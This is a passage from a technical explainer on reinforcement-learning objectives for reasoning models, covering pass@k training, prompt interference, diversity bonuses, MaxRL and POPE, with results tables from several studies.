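| 0 | 70.1 | 83.8 | +0.03 |
| 125 | 69.8 | 84.5 | −0.07 |
| 250 | 69.2 | 85.0 | −0.15 |
| 375 | 68.5 | 85.0 | −0.13 |
| 500 | 67.7 | 85.5 | −0.25 |

Pass@8 rose by 1.65 percentage points and pass@1 fell by 2.40, each with a 95% confidence interval of about ±0.5 points. The gradients for the two objectives were almost at right angles at the start, so even the first updates did little to improve pass@1. By update 125 the gradients conflicted but pass@1 had barely moved, so the conflict came before most of the fall, as one would expect if it was the cause. However, Barakat and colleagues report no matching runs trained for pass@1, so it is hard to rule out that some of the fall came from further training an already heavily tuned model, whatever the objective.

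For code, their evidence consists only of gradient measurements. On HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks, 5.6% of prompt pairs interfered with each other in a 1.5B Qwen model. On 60 tasks from MBPP, a similar set, the share was 23.3% in Llama 3.1 8B. The five strongest conflicts on HumanEval were between tasks the model already solved at least two-thirds of the time. Pass@k training gives such tasks little weight, so these pairs can't explain much of a fall in pass@1.

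The theory also describes a single moment in training. Solve rates and agreement scores change as the model learns, so a conflict may fade and pass@1 may recover. Barakat and colleagues suggest capping the largest weights or reducing the weights of prompts that interfere with the rest, but they have not tested either remedy. Walder and Karkhanis had success switching from k = 8 to k = 1 during training, which fits the theory because all the weights become equal again at k = 1.

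Neglect, rather than interference, may have held back single-answer accuracy in the CodeContests runs. In the 1.5B model, pass@1 fell below its starting point, but in the Llama 70B model it apparently rose from about 17% to 21% with leave-one-out training and to 26% with the mean policy gradient. Neglect alone could explain the smaller gain with leave-one-out training. If the model solves a problem half the time, pass@8 training does almost nothing to make its solution more reliable, even if no other prompt interferes. Measuring the gradient cosine during such a run would help separate the two explanations, since neglect slows the growth of pass@1 without making the cosine negative.

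## How does this fit into the training of reasoning models?

A reasoning model works through a problem at length before it answers. Developers train such models largely by reinforcement learning with a verifier, in a loop. The model samples a group of answers to each prompt, the verifier checks them, a formula converts the results into advantages, and an update makes each answer more or less likely according to its advantage. Tang and colleagues change only the formula. *Beyond Pass@k* (Le Bronnec, Verine and colleagues, 2026) compares later methods that also differ mainly in this formula, so a developer can swap one for another without changing the rest of the system.

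### Training for correctness narrows the answers

Standard training raises pass@1 but tends to make a model's answers more alike. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, measured the effect by comparing trained models with their base models, the same models before reinforcement learning. The trained models did better when k, the number of answers per problem, was small, but the base models overtook them when k reached the tens or hundreds. This happened in mathematics, code and visual reasoning. On Minerva, a set of quantitative problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version at k = 128.

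Such a loss can easily go unnoticed in pass@1. Suppose training lowers the solve rate on one hard problem from 2% to 0.1%. Pass@1 on that problem drops by only 1.9 points, which gains on other problems can outweigh, but pass@128 drops from 92% to 12%. Yue and colleagues found this pattern in their data, where training left more problems with solve rates near 1 and fewer with low ones, but also more with no correct answers. In one run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 steadily fell.

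A user can't undo the damage by sampling more randomly. When Yue and colleagues raised the trained model's temperature until its output was as varied as the base model's, pass@k improved slightly but stayed below the base model's. When they added a small KL penalty, pass@1 stayed about the same and pass@128 was much lower. They also checked for lucky guesses by reading solutions to the hardest problems each model had solved. On GSM8K, the base model had at least one valid solution for 24 of 25 such problems.

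They conclude that current reinforcement learning makes a model quicker to find solutions it could already produce but doesn't teach it fundamentally new reasoning. The first claim is well supported, but the second is harder to establish because whether a model "can" solve a problem depends on how many tries it gets. All six algorithms in their controlled comparison, including PPO and GRPO, also rewarded each answer separately, so the comparison doesn't show what a k-sample objective would do.

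### Munos's next step

Munos also worked on other ways to keep answers varied. *Soft Policy Optimization*, which he and colleagues at Meta published in March 2025, can learn from answers that the current policy did not produce, such as those from earlier in training. The method beat PPO on pass@10 in programming contests.

Six months later, Song, Kempe and Munos (2025) showed in *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* that diversity falls even on the problems a model trains on. They treated a whole training run as a way of drawing samples. A run that passes through the training set t times, drawing n answers per problem each time, draws nt answers to every problem. They compared these with nt answers per problem from the unchanged base model, using Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Qwen 2.5 7B. They trained on 7,500 problems from MATH and 3,840 harder ones from a collection called DAPO.

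The training run found correct answers faster than the base model at first, but by the end it had solved fewer problems with the same number of samples, even though a problem counted as solved if the run had produced a correct answer to it at any point.

This happens because problems affect each other during training. As the model settled on its answers to the problems it could solve, it also tried fewer different answers to the ones it couldn't. When the model gets no correct answers to a problem, GRPO has no reward signal for it, so if problems were independent, the model would have kept treating the unsolved ones much as the base model did. The effect resembles prompt interference, except that a loss of variety spreads between prompts.

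Song and colleagues therefore reward rare answers. Counting whole solutions would be hopeless, because almost every one is unique, but the base models gave fewer than 50 different final answers per problem on average. If N(x, a) is the number of times training has produced final answer a to problem x, the bonus is

$$b(x,a)=\min\left\{1,\ \frac{1}{\sqrt{N(x,a)}}\right\}$$

Munos and colleagues multiply the bonus by 0.1 for Llama or 0.2 for Qwen and add it to the ordinary advantage. They leave the final answer out of the update so that the bonus affects only the reasoning before it. This is meant to stop the model from earning the bonus by adding an unusual number at the end.

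This simple version solved more training problems but did not reliably improve test scores. Bonuses of this kind come from bandit problems, where repeated tries reduce uncertainty about an option's payoff. A verifier scores a given answer the same way every time, so returning to a known wrong answer yields no new information. Song and colleagues suspect that these repeats hurt generalisation.

Their better version subtracts a constant from the bonus. With a constant of 0.5, the term is positive for an answer seen fewer than four times and negative for one seen more than four times. For the MATH problems they set the constant to 1, which the bonus can't exceed, so the term could only discourage repetition. They drop the term when every answer in the group is correct.

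A second method penalises repetition within the current group of answers, without using the history. If five of eight answers agree, each of the five gets a penalty of 4/8, which is then scaled by the same small multiplier. An answer that appears only once gets no penalty. The constant-baseline method encourages the model to try new answers during training, while the group penalty is meant to keep the finished model's answers varied.

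The table gives scores at the end of training, averaged over three runs and over test problems from MATH and two US competitions, AIME and AMC. Each cell shows pass@1 / pass@32, in percent.

| Model and training problems | GRPO | Bonus minus constant | Group penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, MATH | 21.5 / 39.5 | 22.8 / 41.7 | 23.8 / 42.6 |
| Llama, DAPO | 19.6 / 36.2 | 24.2 / 39.3 | 22.7 / 41.0 |
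| Qwen, MATH | 38.1 / 59.3 | 39.1 / 57.8 | 38.2 / 61.0 |
| Qwen, DAPO | 39.9 / 58.0 | 41.9 / 58.9 | 41.2 / 59.4 |

The group penalty raised pass@32 by 1.4 to 4.8 points and never lowered pass@1. However, much of this gain comes from a slower decline late in training. At each method's best point in training, the group penalty's pass@32 was within half a point of GRPO's in all four settings. A developer who stops training at the right moment would therefore gain little in pass@32, though the constant-baseline version's pass@1 was still 1.0 to 2.5 points higher.

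Song and colleagues also give a theoretical reason for counting final answers. They model solutions as K options in a bandit problem and final answers as m outcomes, with m much smaller than K. Regret is the total reward lost by not always choosing the best option. Knowing only that the options fall into m outcomes doesn't help, because worst-case regret over T rounds still grows like the smaller of T and K. If seeing one solution identifies all the others that lead to the same answer, an algorithm can keep regret to the order of √(mT log T), which does not depend on K. No language model generalises that perfectly, and a weaker version of the assumption gives a weaker guarantee.

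Unlike a pass@k objective, these bonuses can change the model when every answer in a group is wrong. The two approaches are compatible, but the bonuses need short final answers that a computer can compare, so they don't work when the answers are programs.

### Variety in code

Le Bronnec and colleagues get around that problem with JPlag, a tool for detecting plagiarised code. JPlag compares the structure of programs and largely ignores changes to variable names or layout. Their reward is the number of correct programs plus a term for the group's diversity, defined as one minus the average similarity between pairs. To divide the credit for diversity, they measure how the group's diversity changes when each program is left out, as Tang and colleagues do for pass@k.

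Their experiments also provide an independent test of Tang and colleagues' centred estimator. These are averages over five training runs of Qwen3-4B on TACO, in percent:

| Training method | pass@1 | pass@10 | pass@100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 25.2 | 40.8 | 51.2 |
| Centred estimator | 15.7 | 35.1 | 49.7 |
| PKPO | 20.6 | 42.3 | 56.4 |
| Correctness plus JPlag diversity | 26.5 | 46.7 | 59.0 |

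Here the centred estimator lost almost ten points at pass@1 and gained nothing at pass@100. Across three models and three benchmarks, though, it had a higher pass@100 than correctness-only training in six of nine cases, and a lower pass@1 in eight. The loss in single-answer accuracy has therefore been more consistent than the gain at pass@100, at least for models of 4 to 8 billion parameters. The estimator did make programs more varied. It raised JPlag diversity above the base model's on 67% of prompts, whereas correctness-only training lowered it on 57%.

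The JPlag reward's largest gains are harder to interpret. On MBPP, it raised Qwen3-4B's average pass@1 from 72.3% to 89.8%, which is surprising for a term that rewards variety. On CodeContests, the same model gained only one point at pass@1, and the 7B Olmo 3 model gained nothing at pass@1 or pass@100. Le Bronnec and colleagues warn that weak tests can reward programs that pass without fully solving the task.

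### Pass@k as a stage, or as one term among many

Chen, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Pass@k Training for Adaptively Balancing Exploration and Exploitation of Large Reasoning Models*, take a model that has already had standard training and use pass@k training to prepare it for further pass@1 training. Their formula gives every possible group of k sampled answers a reward of 1 if the group contains a correct answer. It then standardises these rewards as GRPO does and gives each answer the average advantage of the groups it belongs to.

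Chen and colleagues report that pass@k rose without any loss of pass@1. After a further stage of pass@1 training, a 7B Qwen model scored higher on the Enigmata puzzle set than the same model with standard training alone. It also beat GPT-4o and Claude 3.7, two much larger general models of the time. Walder and Karkhanis follow the same order when they switch from k = 8 to k = 1, training the model first to search for varied solutions and then to be reliable.

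Tajwar and colleagues (2026), in *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*, avoid choosing a single k. Their method, MaxRL, aims to maximise the logarithm of the solve rate, which has a useful expansion:

$$\log p=-\sum_{k=1}^{\infty}\frac{(1-p)^k}{k},\qquad \nabla\log p=\sum_{k=1}^{\infty}\frac{1}{k}\,\nabla\,\text{pass@}k$$

Standard training keeps only the first term, while MaxRL covers the first N − 1 terms when N answers are sampled. MaxRL needs only a tiny change to GRPO's code, which is to divide by the mean of the group's rewards instead of their standard deviation.

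The table shows the advantages for a group of eight answers, where correct answers get a reward of 1 and wrong ones get 0. In each cell, the number before the slash is the advantage of each correct answer, and the number after it is the advantage of each wrong one.

| Method | One correct | Two correct | Six correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 2.65 / −0.38 | 1.73 / −0.58 | 0.58 / −1.73 |
| Leave-one-out, pass@8 | 1 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
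| Chen and colleagues, k = 4 | 1 / −0.14 | 0.52 / −0.17 | 0 / 0 |
| MaxRL | 7 / −1 | 3 / −1 | 0.33 / −1 |

MaxRL gives more weight to hard prompts without neglecting easy ones. With eight terms, a prompt with a solve rate of 0.05 counts 3.4 times as much as one with a solve rate of 0.5, compared with about 90 times under pass@8. MaxRL should therefore suffer less from the neglect of easy prompts that may have held back pass@1 in Tang and colleagues' code experiments.

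The results fit that expectation. Tajwar and colleagues trained a model with 360 million parameters on GSM8K and compared MaxRL with PKPO set to optimise pass@16. MaxRL scored higher even at pass@16, with 60.3% against 53.6%, as well as at pass@1 (33.2% against 30.7%) and pass@1024 (83.4% against 75.9%). It also scored higher on a maze task at every k they tested. With the larger Qwen3-4B, it sometimes only matched PKPO. Tajwar and colleagues suggest that combining many values of k makes better use of the training signal, but they have not tested that explanation.

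MaxRL also bears on the dispute that Yue and colleagues began. Tajwar and colleagues drew 4,096 answers to each of the 30 problems in AIME 2025. The Qwen3-4B base model and the GRPO-trained model each solved 23 problems, while the MaxRL-trained model solved 27, including every problem that either of the others solved. So training for correctness does not have to shrink the set of problems a model can solve.

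Whether it enlarged that set is less certain. The MaxRL model alone solved three problems, with 15 correct answers in total, an average of five per problem. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so uniform guessing would be right about four times in 4,096 tries. The base model assigned these solutions low probability, which suggests that they were new to it, but only checking the reasoning, as Yue and colleagues did, could rule out luck. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that training can take a model beyond its base model's abilities if it follows a curriculum, a planned sequence of problems.

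### Problems the model never solves

Pass@k training favours hard problems, but *POPE* (Qu, Setlur and colleagues, 2026) found that raising k gave worse results on problems that Qwen3-4B-Instruct had failed in all of 128 attempts. The model solved fewer of them within eight tries, and its average reward fell.

If every answer in a group is wrong, no choice of k provides a training signal. Qu and colleagues add that pass@k training shifts reward towards wrong answers, which narrows the gap between them and the rare correct one. This second explanation fits methods that share a group's reward among its members, but not the leave-one-out estimator, which gives wrong answers no credit.

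Their own remedy, also called POPE, adds the opening of a human-written solution to the prompt, just enough for the model to reach a correct answer at least once. It trains on equal numbers of prompts with and without this help. After training, the model solved more of the hard problems even without help. On AIME 2025 and another competition, HMMT 2025, the best scores were 58% at pass@1 and 83% at pass@16, compared with 48% and 77% for the base model.

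Song and colleagues' bonuses produce a signal even when every answer is wrong. On 996 problems that the Llama base model had failed 512 times each, the bonuses helped the model find more solutions during training. But training on those problems didn't meaningfully improve results on the test set, with or without the bonuses.

### Use in practice

All of this evidence comes from research experiments. Tang and colleagues did their work at Meta, and Chen and colleagues at ByteDance's Seed laboratory, so at least two large developers know the technique well. But this doesn't show that either company, or any other, has trained a released model on a k-sample objective.

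The method is also less suited to self-correction and other sequential procedures, which, as Tang and colleagues acknowledge, do not treat all samples alike. A k-sample objective assumes independent answers whose order doesn't matter. When a model reads its first attempt before writing a second, removing the first would change everything after it, so the leave-one-out comparison no longer isolates one attempt's contribution. A developer could still sample several complete answers, each with its own corrections, and score them as a group, but the method would then credit each answer as a whole, without identifying which correction had helped.
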